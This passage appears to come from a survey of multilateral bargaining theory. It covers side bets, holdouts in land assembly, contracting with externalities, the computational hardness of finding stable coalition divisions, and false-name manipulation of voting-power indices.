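With some shared goods, one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, but a provider can exclude people who don't pay. Norman's examples are cable television and recorded music. He found that large groups can provide such goods under certain conditions, and that charging a fixed fee is almost as good as the best possible procedure.

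Suppose the farms consider a flood-warning service instead of a wall. It also costs $25 per farm in the district, but only farms that pay a $60 fee receive warnings. If each farm would gain either $100 or nothing, about 500 out of 1,000 will pay. Their fees bring in $30,000, which covers the service's $25,000 cost. The group can promise to start the service only if at least 417 farms sign up, which is enough to break even.

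A fee doesn't always raise enough money. Suppose each farm's gain is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. A $50 fee then raises the most money. Half the farms would pay it, so the group would collect $25 per farm in the district. A service that costs $30 per farm would be worth having, since the average gain is $50, but no fee would cover its cost. Even when a fee can cover the cost, it excludes farms that the service could warn at no extra cost.

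In a real negotiation, this remedy works only if the parties can deny the benefits to those who refuse to contribute. Members of a trade agreement can withhold its benefits from outsiders, but countries that reduce carbon emissions cannot prevent other countries from benefiting.

### Using what the parties know about one another

If one party's value gives information about another's, the group can use side bets to make lying expensive. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea for auctions in the 1980s. Neeman illustrates it with two parties who each believe there is a two-thirds chance that the other has the same value.

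Suppose two farm owners have these beliefs about a flood wall, and each gains either $100 or nothing. An owner who claims to gain nothing has to accept a bet. He receives $100 if the other owner claims the same, and pays $200 otherwise. If his claim is true, he breaks even on average, because 2/3 × 100 = 1/3 × 200. If he is lying, he loses $100 on average, because the other owner probably gains as well. The group can therefore charge an owner who gains from the wall up to the full $100 without giving him a reason to lie.

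In theory, a group can extract almost everything its members would gain, even if their values are only slightly related, by making each member's payment a bet on what the others report. But the bets then become very large. If two owners have a 51% chance of having the same value, an owner who claims to gain nothing must win $2,450 when the other owner claims the same and lose $2,550 otherwise, so that a liar loses $100 on average. The parties must accept such risks, be able to pay, and not collude on their reports.

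Neeman found that because the bets reveal what a party believes about the others, they reveal its own value only if parties with the same beliefs always have the same value. An owner who expects all his neighbours to gain from the wall may gain nothing himself because he is about to sell his farm. If every set of beliefs leaves enough doubt about a party's value, the probability of building the wall again goes to zero as the group grows. This result holds even if the parties are risk-neutral, can pay any amount and do not collude.

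Pesendorfer's model of pollution claims avoids bets that people can lose, because residents never have to pay anything. Their harms depend partly on a common cause that nobody observes, such as how toxic the pollution is. If the group is large enough, the plant can open if and only if opening is efficient, as long as its revenue covers the payments to residents on average.

Suppose there are 100 residents, the plant earns $60 per resident, and each resident suffers either $100 of harm or none. Every number of harmed residents from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the plant should open if no more than 60 are harmed. A mediator promises to pay harmed residents $1,830 each, but only if all 100 report harm. A harmed resident thinks there is a 2% chance of this, so the promise is worth about $36 to him, which equals the harm he expects from the plant. An unharmed resident who lied would have only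 a 0.02% chance of receiving the money, so the mediator can pay him 36 cents to report honestly. The payments average about $18 per resident, about half the plant's average revenue of $36 per resident.

Few real communities would accept this arrangement. When the plant opens, the harmed residents receive nothing, because the mediator pays them only if everyone reports harm and the plant stays closed. If that happens, the mediator owes $183,000 and receives no revenue from the plant, which could have earned at most $6,000. The residents could also agree to all claim harm, whether or not it is true.

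This works only if the parties' values are related. Covering the payments only on average is not enough, since the flood wall calculations allow that too. If revenue must cover the payments every time, Pesendorfer proves only that a large group can open the plant with some positive probability.

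## One deal at a time or all at once

Two fully informed parties can usually settle, so one way to avoid the difficulties of a large negotiation is to split it into two-party deals. A developer, a debtor or a government could settle with each of the other parties in turn. Whether this works depends on how much each deal affects the value of the others.

### The last owner's advantage

A developer needs three plots of land for a building. All three together are worth 120 to her, but any one or two are worth nothing. She buys from owners A, B and C in that order, pays each one on signing, and can't recover the money if a later owner refuses. The owners have no other use for the land, and in each deal the developer and the owner split equally whatever the two of them gain by agreeing.

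When she bargains with C, she has already paid A and B and can't recover that money. C's plot is worth the full 120 to her, so C gets 60 and she keeps 60, before subtracting what she paid A and B. Working backward, B's plot is worth 60 to her, so B gets 30. A's plot is worth 30, so A gets 15 and she ends up with 15. If all four were patient and bargained together, each would get 30 in the stationary equilibrium.

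The equal splits have some theoretical support. *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* (Abreu and Manea, 2023) shows that if a seller can deal with only one partner next, that partner can take half of the seller's gains from all later deals.

Suppose each plot is worth 20 to its owner, so the purchase creates a surplus of 60. C would sell for 70, leaving the developer 50. B's plot is therefore worth 50 to her, and B would sell for 35, leaving her 15. A's plot is then worth only 15 to her, but he won't sell for less than 20, so she never starts. With n plots worth V together and r each to their owners, she starts only if V is more than (2ⁿ − 1)r, even though the purchase creates a surplus whenever V is more than nr. For ten plots, V must be more than 1,023r for her to start, but only more than 10r for the purchase to create a surplus.

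She can avoid this problem by making every payment conditional on buying all three plots. If C refuses, she owes A and B nothing. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the purchase goes ahead whenever there is a surplus, at prices of 50 for A, 35 for B and 27.5 for C. A now gets the most, because part of any increase in his price comes out of what B and C will get. The developer gains only 7.5. She would do much better with a single final offer of slightly over 20 to each owner, valid only if all three accept. This works only if the owners believe she won't return with a better offer.

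### Owners who wait to be last

When payments aren't conditional, every owner would like to sell last. If the developer can move back and forth between owners, each may hold out to be last.

Suppose she needs only two plots, again worth 120 together and nothing to their owners, and δ = 0.9. She visits A and B in alternate rounds until one sells, and a coin toss decides who names the price at each visit. After the first sale, she and the remaining owner each expect to get 60 in the next round, which is worth 54 at the time of the first sale.

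In one stationary equilibrium, A refuses to sell until B has sold. If A waits, he can expect 60 two rounds later, which is worth 48.6 now. The developer would pay him at most 29.7 now, because she can expect 27 from dealing with B in the next round. B can't use the same tactic, because if B refused, the developer would only visit A, who would also refuse, and then return to B. B and the developer therefore split the 54, and the developer's visit to A before B has sold wastes a round.

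In another stationary equilibrium, both owners are willing to sell immediately, but the first sells for about 49. The developer then expects only about 5, so she does better in the equilibrium with delay, where she expects 24, even though the delay is wasteful.

Such delays can add up. If n owners are patient enough, n − 1 of them may refuse before the first sale, n − 2 before the second, and so on. That wastes n(n − 1)/2 rounds in total, or 45 for ten owners.

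In *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining*, Cai (2003) proved a result of this kind for one active party who bargains with several passive ones, one at a time. The model has a finite number of stationary equilibria, some with wasteful delay, and the longest possible delay grows with the square of the number of parties. In *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, Cai (2000) found that parties using binding cash contracts may never agree if there are many of them.

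These outcomes are possible but not inevitable. Chen and Luo (2008) also found an equilibrium with delay under binding cash contracts, but showed that other equilibria can support every efficient division that leaves nobody below the reversion point. Letting the parties negotiate the order doesn't remove the problem. In Suh and Wen (2003), *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Protocol*, each pair bargains over who will leave the talks and with how much, and some equilibria are still inefficient.

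### Offers that affect those who refuse

In the cases so far, the other sales affected an owner who refused to sell only if he later sold too. But a deal often helps or harms people who refuse to sign. In *Contracting with Externalities*, Segal (1999) studied one party that makes offers to many others when each one's payoff depends on who else signs.

Imagine a firm with two shares, held by different people. Each share is worth 10 under the present managers, 18 if an investor buys one share, and 20 if she buys both and takes full control. The efficient outcome is for her to buy both, which makes the firm worth 40.

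If she makes public offers that she can't change, she will buy only one share. She offers 10 to one owner, who accepts because his share would still be worth 10 if he refused, and she makes a profit of 8. If she bid for both shares, each owner could refuse and keep a share worth 18, so she would have to pay 18 for each and would make only 4. Because she buys only one share, the firm ends up worth 36.

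Her profit is the total surplus minus what the others could get by refusing, so she gains by making refusal less attractive. She therefore tends to make too few deals when deals benefit those who refuse, and too many when deals harm them. Segal proves this for cases where the total surplus depends only on the total amount traded, and gives a counterexample where it doesn't.

Exclusive contracts are an example of parties making too many deals. A seller asks three buyers to promise not to buy from a cheaper rival, who will enter the market only if at least two buyers remain free. The rival's entry would be worth 10 to each free buyer, and preventing it is worth 6 per buyer to the seller. A buyer who expects the other two to sign gains nothing by refusing, so he signs for almost nothing. When all three sign, the seller gains 18 in total and the buyers lose 30. All three refusing is also an equilibrium,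 but Segal focuses on the one that the party making the offers prefers.

### Public and private offers

The results change if each person sees only his own offer. Segal assumes that someone who gets an unexpected offer still believes the others got the offers he expected them to get.

If both shareholders expected the investor to buy only one share, she could secretly buy one for 10 and the other for 18, making a profit of 12 on shares worth 40. The shareholders can foresee this, so in equilibrium she pays 18 for each share and makes only 4. Secrecy halves her profit but leads to the efficient outcome.

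With other goods, secrecy is harmful. Suppose a supplier sells to two retailers, its goods cost nothing to make, and the retail price is 120 minus the total number of units. The three firms earn the most, 3,600, if each retailer sells 30 units. Public offers can achieve this. With private offers, once the first retailer has agreed to buy 30, the supplier and the second retailer gain by trading 45. The price then falls from 60 to 45, and the first retailer takes in 1,350 instead of 1,800. Each retailer expects such dealings, so they end up buying 40 units each and the three firms earn 3,200. (Shoppers benefit from the lower price, but they aren't parties to the deal.)

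Public offers are distorted by their effects on people who refuse, while private offers are distorted by their effects on people who sign. How much those who sign are affected depends on what they hold afterward. A shareholder who has sold everything no longer cares what happens to the firm, but a retailer with 30 units in stock cares a great deal about the price.

### Making each deal depend on every reply

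The investor can do better still by offering 10 for each share on condition that both owners sell. An owner who refuses stops the whole takeover and keeps a share worth 10, so both accept. The firm reaches its full value and the investor makes 20. Segal proves that a party who can set any such conditions will always choose an efficient outcome and take the whole gain, because she can threaten each refuser with the worst consequence available. When deals harm those who refuse, she threatens to sign up everyone else.

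Each owner accepts because he is pivotal, and that is hard to arrange in a large group. If each acceptance has a 1% chance of getting lost, all of them arrive 90% of the time with ten owners, 37% with 100, and almost never with 1,000. The investor could require fewer acceptances, but then, as with the flood wall, one owner's reply would rarely be pivotal in a large group.

Segal shows that if the expected number of lost replies keeps growing with the group, no set of conditions can overcome this. In the limit, people act as if their replies made no difference. The investor then makes no bid if a takeover costs her anything. Mailath and Postlewaite's result depended on parties hiding how much they valued the project, but here everyone's values are known and a few lost replies are enough to prevent agreement.

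### Pairs that take other deals as given

Economists who study many contracts at once, such as those between insurers and hospitals, often use a simplification called "Nash-in-Nash". They assume that each pair agrees on the Nash bargaining solution for its own contract while taking all the other contracts as fixed, so the contracts together form a Nash equilibrium among the pairs.

This is reasonable if the value of each deal doesn't depend on the others. It fails for the developer who needs all three plots. If she assumes that A and B will sell whatever happens with C, C's plot adds 120, and she pays half of that, 60. The same holds for A and B, so she would pay 180 for land worth 120. The opposite error occurs if she needs only one of the three plots. Each plot adds nothing once she has the others, so each owner gets nothing, even though she would have no building if all three refused.

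Treating the deals separately can also weaken a party's bargaining position. Abreu and Manea studied a seller who chooses which buyer to approach in each round, after which a coin toss decides who names the price. Everyone is very patient and knows what the good is worth to each buyer, and no buyer cares who else gets one. If the seller has enough for everyone, she gets half of each buyer's value in the stationary equilibrium, so she earns 6 in total from buyers who value the good at 5, 4 and 3.

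If she has only two units, she earns 7. She can sell first to the buyer with the lowest value, who pays the full 3 because he would otherwise risk being left out. She can then charge the highest-value buyer 4, because she could sell to the remaining buyer at that price instead. A seller with three units therefore gains by committing to sell only two, although this reduces the total value of the sales from 12 to at most 9. Abreu and Manea show that, within a broad class of commitments, she does best by leaving out exactly one buyer without saying in advance which one.

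By contrast, in a model by Ho and Lee (2019), the seller sends a separate representative to each buyer. The representatives can't coordinate the order of sales, so each gets either half the buyer's value or what the first excluded buyer would pay, whichever is larger. In this example, they would get 3 from each of two buyers, or 6 in total, and the seller would not gain by restricting supply.

Excluding a buyer doesn't always raise the seller's earnings. When the buyers value a unit at 4, 3 and 1, the seller earns 4 whether she has two units or three. With two units, there are three kinds of stationary equilibrium, and in one of them the buyer with the lowest value gets a unit a quarter of the time. The parties still trade in every round, so the waste comes from units going to the wrong buyer rather than from delay.

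### When opponents see each other's results

A concession in one dispute may reveal how a party will behave in another, even if the two disputes have nothing else in common. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) model a central party C that bargains with A and B at the same time. Any of the three may be stubborn, meaning it never gives in, and only the party itself knows whether it is. Each dispute ends when one side gives in, whereas in Miettinen and Vanberg's model the parties announced binding demands before a group vote.

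With only two parties, a reputation for stubbornness is valuable. In Abreu and Gul's 2000 model, the party less likely to be stubborn gives in immediately with some probability. If one party has a 10% chance of being stubborn and the other has a 15% chance, the first gives in immediately with probability 1 − 10/15, or one third. If it doesn't, both parties then give in at the same steady rate.

When concessions are public, C concedes to both opponents at once. If it conceded only to A, B would learn that C isn't stubborn and would wait for C to concede to it as well.

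Suppose each dispute is over 100, and the party that gives in gets 40 while the other gets 60. By Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's formulas, parties that aren't stubborn can expect these payoffs:

| Party | Chance of being stubborn | Separate, private disputes | Public concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 52.5 | 47.9 |
| B | 10% | 40 | 45 |
| C, from both disputes | 15% | 86.7 | 80 |

If the bargaining were private, B would often give in to C immediately. When it is public, A can wait at first because of its strong reputation, and C concedes to both opponents at the start with a probability of 25%. This benefits B, even though B is the weakest party. If C's dispute with A were over 300 instead of 100, C would be more likely to concede at the start, so B would get 49.4.

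Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that this may help small holdout creditors when a government is also negotiating with larger ones. Making concessions public changes nothing if C's reputation is at least as strong as each opponent's. If A has the strongest reputation and C the weakest, C gets the same total as when concessions are private, but B gets more and A gets less.

Hiding who gave in doesn't solve C's problem. If B learns only that A and C have settled, it still considers C less likely to be stubborn, because two stubborn parties would never have settled. C can then lose even if all three start with the same reputation. C can also lose if it finishes the dispute with A before starting the one with B. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser found a similar result in a numerical example with three opponents, but haven't proved it for larger groups.

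### When to split a negotiation

Splitting a negotiation into separate deals works well when each deal has the same value whatever happens to the others, the central party can deal with everyone, and opponents learn nothing useful from earlier settlements. A shop selling ordinary goods meets these conditions, but a developer assembling land does not, because owners who haven't yet sold can reduce the value of every earlier purchase by refusing to sell.

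The outcome also depends on who can deal with whom. In *Multilateral Bargaining in Networks*, parties can bargain only with their neighbours and can buy out one another's connections with upfront payments. An efficient stationary equilibrium exists at every discount factor if everyone is connected to everyone else or the parties form a circle, but delay is common in other networks. Abreu and Manea, in *Markov Equilibria in a Model of Bargaining in Networks*, found that when the next connected pair to meet is chosen at random, some networks have only inefficient stationary equilibria, even if the parties are very patient.

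When all parties are invited to negotiate at once, some may stay away. In the model in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018), talks then resume in the next round with any existing contract still in force. If there is little chance that talks will end for good, the model has an efficient equilibrium in which everyone takes part immediately and agrees on the Nash bargaining solution, though other equilibria may exist.

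A compromise is to negotiate each deal separately but let none take effect until all are signed. This removes the developer's risk of paying for useless plots. It also gives every owner a veto over the whole project, so it works better with three owners than with a thousand.

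## The computation needed to find a stable division

If many parties negotiate everything at once, someone has to find a division that no coalition would rather leave, which may mean checking a great many coalitions. A group of n parties can form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, counting single parties and the whole group, or 7 for three parties, 1,023 for ten and about 1.1 billion for 30. A computer that checks a billion coalitions a second would need about a second for 30 parties and 40 trillion years for 100. Each new party doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parties in the same time.

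The number of coalitions doesn't determine how hard the problem is. A navigation app finds the shortest route between two cities without trying each of the enormous number of possible routes. Computer scientists want to know whether the core allows a similar shortcut. They call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power, such as the square, of the length of the problem's description.

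A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every question whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. A question is coNP-complete if its "no" answers are quick to check and a fast method for answering it would give one for every other question of that kind. Deciding whether a division is in the core is often coNP-complete. Naming one coalition that would gain by leaving proves that a division is unstable, but there is usually no known short proof that no such coalition exists.

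### Parties on a network

If a game is described by listing what every coalition can earn, the list takes so long to read that any further computation looks fast by comparison. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, therefore studied a game with a short description. Each pair of parties has a link with a weight, which is positive if the two gain by working together and negative if they lose. A coalition's value, v(S), is the sum of the weights of all links between its members. For 100 parties, 4,950 weights determine the value of every coalition.

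Suppose A and B gain 4 by working together, A and C gain 3, and B and C lose 2 because they are rivals. All three together earn 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. Splitting each pair's gain or loss equally between its members gives A 3.5, B 1 and C 0.5. This division is in the core because no party or pair could earn more on its own. A and B get 4.5 but would earn 4 by themselves, A and C get 4 but would earn 3, and B and C get 1.5 but would lose 2.

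If the rivalry costs 4 instead of 2, the total falls to 3. A and B can still earn 4 without C, and C can earn zero alone. No division of 3 gives A and B at least 4 together and C at least zero, so the core is empty.

Deng and Papadimitriou proved that the core is non-empty if and only if, however the parties are split into two sides, the total weight of the links between the sides is not negative. If the total is negative for some split, the two sides would earn more apart than together, so at least one of them has a reason to leave. If it is never negative, dividing each link's weight equally between its two parties gives every coalition what it could earn alone plus half the weight of its links to outsiders, so no coalition gains by leaving.

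If no link has a negative weight, the core is therefore never empty, and a fast algorithm can test any proposed division. If some weights are positive and others negative, finding a negative split is NP-hard. Deciding whether a given division is in the core is then coNP-complete, and so is deciding whether the core is non-empty.

So the parties can quickly calculate the most promising division, but may be unable to tell whether it is stable. They would gain nothing by looking for a more stable one, because Deng and Papadimitriou also proved that splitting each link equally gives the nucleolus, the division that minimizes the largest gain any group could make by leaving.

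Stable divisions are also easy to compute with for some networks with negative links. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2008) reports Ieong and Shoham's result that both questions can be answered quickly if the network is close to a tree, with few closed loops. Greco and colleagues also proved that the bargaining set is probably harder to check than the core, because every threat to leave requires a search for a counter-offer.

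When the core of this network game is empty, the parties would always earn more in two separate groups. By contrast, Aivazian and Callen's factories and laundry earn the most together but still have no stable division.

### Teams, votes and preferences

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Complexity of constructing solutions in the core based on synergies among coalitions*, assumed that merging never reduces earnings and listed only the coalitions whose members earn more together than they could in smaller groups. Any other coalition earns whatever it can by splitting into the best combination of listed ones. Checking whether a given division is stable is fast, because only the listed coalitions matter, but deciding whether the core is non-empty is NP-hard. The hard part is working out how much the whole group can earn, because each party can join only one coalition at a time and there are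 a great many ways to sort the parties into coalitions. Once that total is known, deciding whether the core is non-empty is also fast.

Weighted voting is a simpler case, in which each party has a number of votes and any coalition with enough votes gets the whole pie. The core is non-empty if and only if some party has a veto, meaning the others can't win without it. One can check for a veto by removing each party in turn and counting whether the others still have enough votes to win.

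| Description of the game | Is a given division in the core? | Is the core non-empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Network without negative weights | Fast | Always |
| Network with some negative weights | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| List of teams that gain by merging | Fast | NP-hard |
| Weighted votes | Fast | Fast |

Similar problems arise without money. In a hedonic game, each party cares only about which coalition it joins, as when students form study groups. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) completes a series of results on versions in which parties also care about how satisfied their friends are. In all of them, it is coNP-complete to check that no group of parties would rather leave and form its own coalition. No one yet knows how hard it is to tell whether a stable arrangement exists.

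### Paying parties to stay

When the core is empty, an outsider can offer the parties money if they all stay in the agreement. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest payment that makes some division stable. For Aivazian and Callen's firms it is $1,000 a period, because the three-way agreement earns that much less than it would take to satisfy every pair.

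A charge for leaving can have the same effect. If the firms share their gain equally, keeping a pair from breaking away takes a charge of $667, or about $333 per firm. Across all three firms, that adds up to $1,000, the same amount as the subsidy. *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (2025) sets out a general link between such charges and subsidies for groups that share a cost, such as customers on one delivery route.

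Bachrach and colleagues proved that if merging groups never reduces their combined earnings, the subsidy needed for a stable division (the cost of stability) is at most √n − 1 times the pie, meaning what all n parties earn together. For 100 parties, that limit is nine pies. Their proof uses cases that come close to the limit. For example, 57 parties can be arranged in 57 groups of eight so that any two groups share exactly one member. If each of these groups can seize the whole pie, a stable division needs a subsidy of more than six pies. If the parties are interchangeable, the subsidy is never more than one pie. For example, when any bare majority can take everything, the subsidy is half a pie for three parties and 0.98 of a pie for 101.

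Calculating the exact subsidy can be hard even in weighted voting. Suppose five parties have 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3 votes, and a coalition needs 16 of the 32 to win. The parties with 9 and 7 votes can win together, and so can the other three. Each side therefore demands a whole pie, so the subsidy has to be at least 1. If the votes are 9, 8, 6, 6 and 3, no coalition has exactly 16, so every winning coalition has at least 17. Giving the parties 1/17 of a pie per vote satisfies every winning coalition. This takes 32/17 of a pie in total, so a subsidy of 15/17, or about 0.88, is enough.

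Bachrach and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given subsidy is enough to make a division stable is coNP-complete. Their proof uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and it relies on parties having enormous numbers of votes. They also found a fast exact method for modest numbers, such as seats in a parliament. For numbers of any size, they found a fast method that comes within any chosen percentage of the smallest sufficient subsidy, so a sponsor willing to overpay by 1% can avoid the hard computation.

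### Checking only some coalitions

Constraint generation is a common way to avoid listing every coalition. It starts with any division, finds the coalition that would gain most by leaving, adjusts the division to satisfy it, and repeats until no coalition would gain by leaving. In the warehouse example, the first proposal left A and B $5 million short of what they could earn together. Moving $5 million from C to A satisfies that pair, and no other coalition would then gain by leaving, so the method adds only one constraint.

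This method gives an exact result. Bachrach and colleagues proved that a version of it is fast if the most dissatisfied coalition can be found quickly. In a network with negative weights, finding that coalition is as hard as the original problem.

Another approach is to draw coalitions at random. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024) used this to estimate the least core in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*. In its simplest form, their method moves some of the total to the members of any sampled coalition that gets less than it could earn alone. On 2,500 weighted voting games with 100 parties each, they compared a refined version with the method in Yan and Procaccia's *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (2021), which samples a fixed set of coalitions and finds the best division for that set. Given the same computing time, the newer method usually found more stable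 divisions, though the older one sometimes did better when a coalition needed about half the votes to win.

Gemp and colleagues proved that their method converges on the least core, but halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many steps. To measure how stable each division was, they checked it against 50,000 random coalitions out of about 10³⁰, a sample that could easily miss the coalition with the most to gain. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments, which treat pieces of training data as the parties. They found the sampled least core hard to apply because the results depended heavily on the machine-learning problem.

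A weaker goal is a division that most coalitions could not improve on by leaving. In *Learning Cooperative Games*, Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015) proved that this is possible in every game of this kind in which the parties can divide money. They sample coalitions, find out what each could earn on its own, and calculate the division with the smallest total payment that gives every sampled coalition at least that much. With high probability, that division will also satisfy nearly all coalitions drawn in the same way. Its total payment is never more than full stability would require.

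*A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) implies that the sample needs to grow only roughly in proportion to the number of parties. By a standard formula for such problems, a sample of about 5,000 coalitions for 30 parties, or about 13,000 for 100, is enough to be 99.9% confident that at least 99% of coalitions drawn in the same way could not gain by rejecting the division. *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (2023) gives similar guarantees when coalition values are uncertain and each party has only its own private sample of them.

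The remaining 1% could still be a problem. With 30 parties and all coalitions equally likely, it includes about 11 million coalitions, and a party that wants better terms will search for one of them instead of choosing at random. The guarantee also depends on future coalitions resembling past ones. Balcan and colleagues note that if every coalition in the sample had at most two members, the division is likely to be stable only against pairs. Without money, even this weaker goal cannot always be achieved. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) cites a theorem that a class of hedonic games has a fast method only if there is also a fast way to find an arrangement that no sampled coalition would leave.

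*A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) presents a method that calculates many corner points of the core and accepts any division that lies between them. Every division it accepts is stable, although it may reject some stable ones near the edge of the core. But each calculation still includes a condition for every coalition, so the method doesn't remove the difficulty of having a billion coalitions.

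### What hardness means for negotiators

These results concern the worst cases of each type of game as the number of parties grows, so we can infer little from them about a particular negotiation among a few parties. The European Union's 27 members could form about 134 million coalitions, which a computer could check quickly if someone knew what each coalition could achieve. Balcan and colleagues consider the lack of this information a much bigger obstacle than computation. For example, a manager who wanted to divide bonuses so that no group of employees had a reason to leave would need to know what every possible group could earn on its own.

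Bargaining can succeed even when a stable division is hard to find or recognise. Camacho and colleagues point out that negotiators may find it extremely difficult to check whether a proposal is stable before accepting it. But a dissatisfied group has to solve much the same problem to find a profitable way to leave. In the network game, checking a division is hard because it is hard to find a coalition that would gain by leaving. An agreement may therefore last even though the core is empty, because nobody can find the coalition that would break it.

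This protection is unreliable because a hard problem can have many easy cases, and two parties who know they work well together may notice a profitable deviation without searching for one. A party that finds a deviation can quickly prove to the others it needs that it is profitable. If only one party has the computing power to search, it can use what it finds to demand a larger share. Giving every negotiator a more capable AI agent would help the parties find stable divisions where they exist, but it would also make agreements easier to break where no stable division exists.

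The computation in Conitzer and Sandholm's game threatens efficiency more directly. Parties who can't work out the best way to form teams may agree to a wasteful plan, even if everyone is honest and nobody wants to leave. This failure can occur with only two parties, since two firms dividing hundreds of linked tasks can face a similar difficulty.

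## Copies and false identities where votes or shares go by headcount

In the models described so far, the list of parties is fixed in advance. On the internet, one party may be able to join a negotiation under several names, and a computer program can create new participants by copying itself. Either can change the outcome if the rules give each participant a vote or a share.

Suppose two parties divide a surplus equally. If one of them poses as two parties, it gets 2/3 instead of 1/2. With k identities it gets k/(k + 1), which is about 91% for ten identities.

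Bargaining under unanimity can give the same result. If a lottery among identities picks each proposer, a party with two of the three identities proposes two thirds of the time. Its expected share equals its chance of proposing, so that share also rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The extra veto doesn't contribute to the gain, since one veto is enough to block any deal.

Majority rule rewards copies even more. In Baron and Ferejohn's game with three members and δ = 0.9, each member expects a share of 0.33. If A adds one copy with the same preferences, a majority is three of four votes, so nothing can pass without A's consent, and A's expected share rises to 0.85. With two copies, A holds three of the five votes and can pass any proposal alone. Its expected share is then 0.94, short of the whole only because B or C sometimes proposes first.

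### Why joining forces can weaken bargainers

John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can be worse off bargaining as a coalition than separately. If three parties split something equally, each gets a third, but if two of them merge into a single bargainer, an equal split gives the pair 1/2 instead of 2/3. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, because workers and firms usually form unions and cartels to become stronger.

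Chae and Heidhues's explanation, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, is that each separate party has a "right to talk", and a merged pair gives up one of its two rights. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, interprets this as the right to make proposals. In his model, the members of each coalition first agree on a proposal, and a lottery then picks one coalition's proposal for the others to accept or reject. If each coalition's chance of being picked is proportional to its membership, the merged pair gets 2/3 again.

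Merging can help a pair even when it has only one right to talk. In an example that Vidal-Puga reworks, two parties can earn 2 together, a third can earn 2.69 alone, and all three can earn 5.19. He measures what they expect from separate bargaining by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds when the parties join in random order. This gives the pair 2.27. If the pair merges and has one right to talk, it gets its own 2 plus half of the extra 0.5 earned by joining with the third party, or 2.25, slightly less than before. With two rights to talk, it gets two thirds of the extra, or 2.33 in total. If the pair could earn 2.5 by itself, merging would help it under either rule. The 2012 version of the article reports that keeping the right to talk removes the paradox in all convex games, where a party adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one.

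When membership is easy to fake, this remedy rewards parties for using false names, because it rewards coalitions for their size. Suppose parties 1 and 2 can produce a value of 1 together, and party 3 contributes nothing. If party 3 joins party 2, their coalition proposes two thirds of the time. By Vidal-Puga's formula, party 1's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, while party 2 gets 7/12 and party 3 gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga defends this result by arguing that even a party that contributes nothing may have bargaining power. But if party 3 is only another name for party 2, then party 2 gets the full 2/3.

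### Splitting a fixed number of votes

Many groups tie votes to something harder to copy than a name, such as money or company shares. A party that splits into several identities then gains no votes, and if those identities vote together, they can pass or block the same proposals the party could before. The party may still gain if the group divides money using a formula based on each identity's voting power.

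Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, studied two such formulas. If parties join a coalition one by one, the party whose votes first make it large enough to win is pivotal. A party's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal. Its Banzhaf index, which doesn't depend on order, is the number of coalitions that would win with the party but lose without it, divided by the sum of these numbers for all parties.

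In their example, three parties have two votes each, so each has an index of 1/3. One of them then splits into two identities with one vote each. The result depends on how many votes a coalition needs:

| Votes needed, out of 6 | Before the split | Shapley–Shubik index after | Banzhaf index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If a coalition needs all six votes, all four identities are necessary, so each has an index of 1/4. If it needs five, it can win without one of the small identities, but it must include both large parties. A small identity is then pivotal only if it joins third and the other small one joins last, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders. The two small identities therefore have a combined index of 4/24, or 1/6.

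Splitting can also increase a party's power under one formula and reduce it under the other. Suppose one party has two votes, four others have one each, and a coalition needs five votes to win. If the largest party splits into two parties with one vote each, their combined Shapley–Shubik index is 0.33, down from 0.40, while their combined Banzhaf index is 0.33, up from 0.29.

Aziz and colleagues proved that when one of n parties splits in two, its Shapley–Shubik index can rise to at most 2n/(n + 1) times its original value, or fall to as little as 2/(n + 1) of it. With ten parties, a split could therefore raise or cut the index by up to 82%. The Banzhaf index can at most double, and can't fall below 1/n of its original value. These limits assume that only one party splits. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) gives limits that hold for any combination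 of splits.

A bad split can leave a party worse off, so the party needs to know which splits would help. Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any beneficial split exists is NP-hard. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2013) strengthens this result for the Shapley–Shubik index, where there is probably not even a short proof that a beneficial split exists. This difficulty offers weak protection in practice, because Aziz and colleagues also describe a fast method for cases where the numbers of votes are modest, and randomised methods for other cases.

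### Hidden and divided skills

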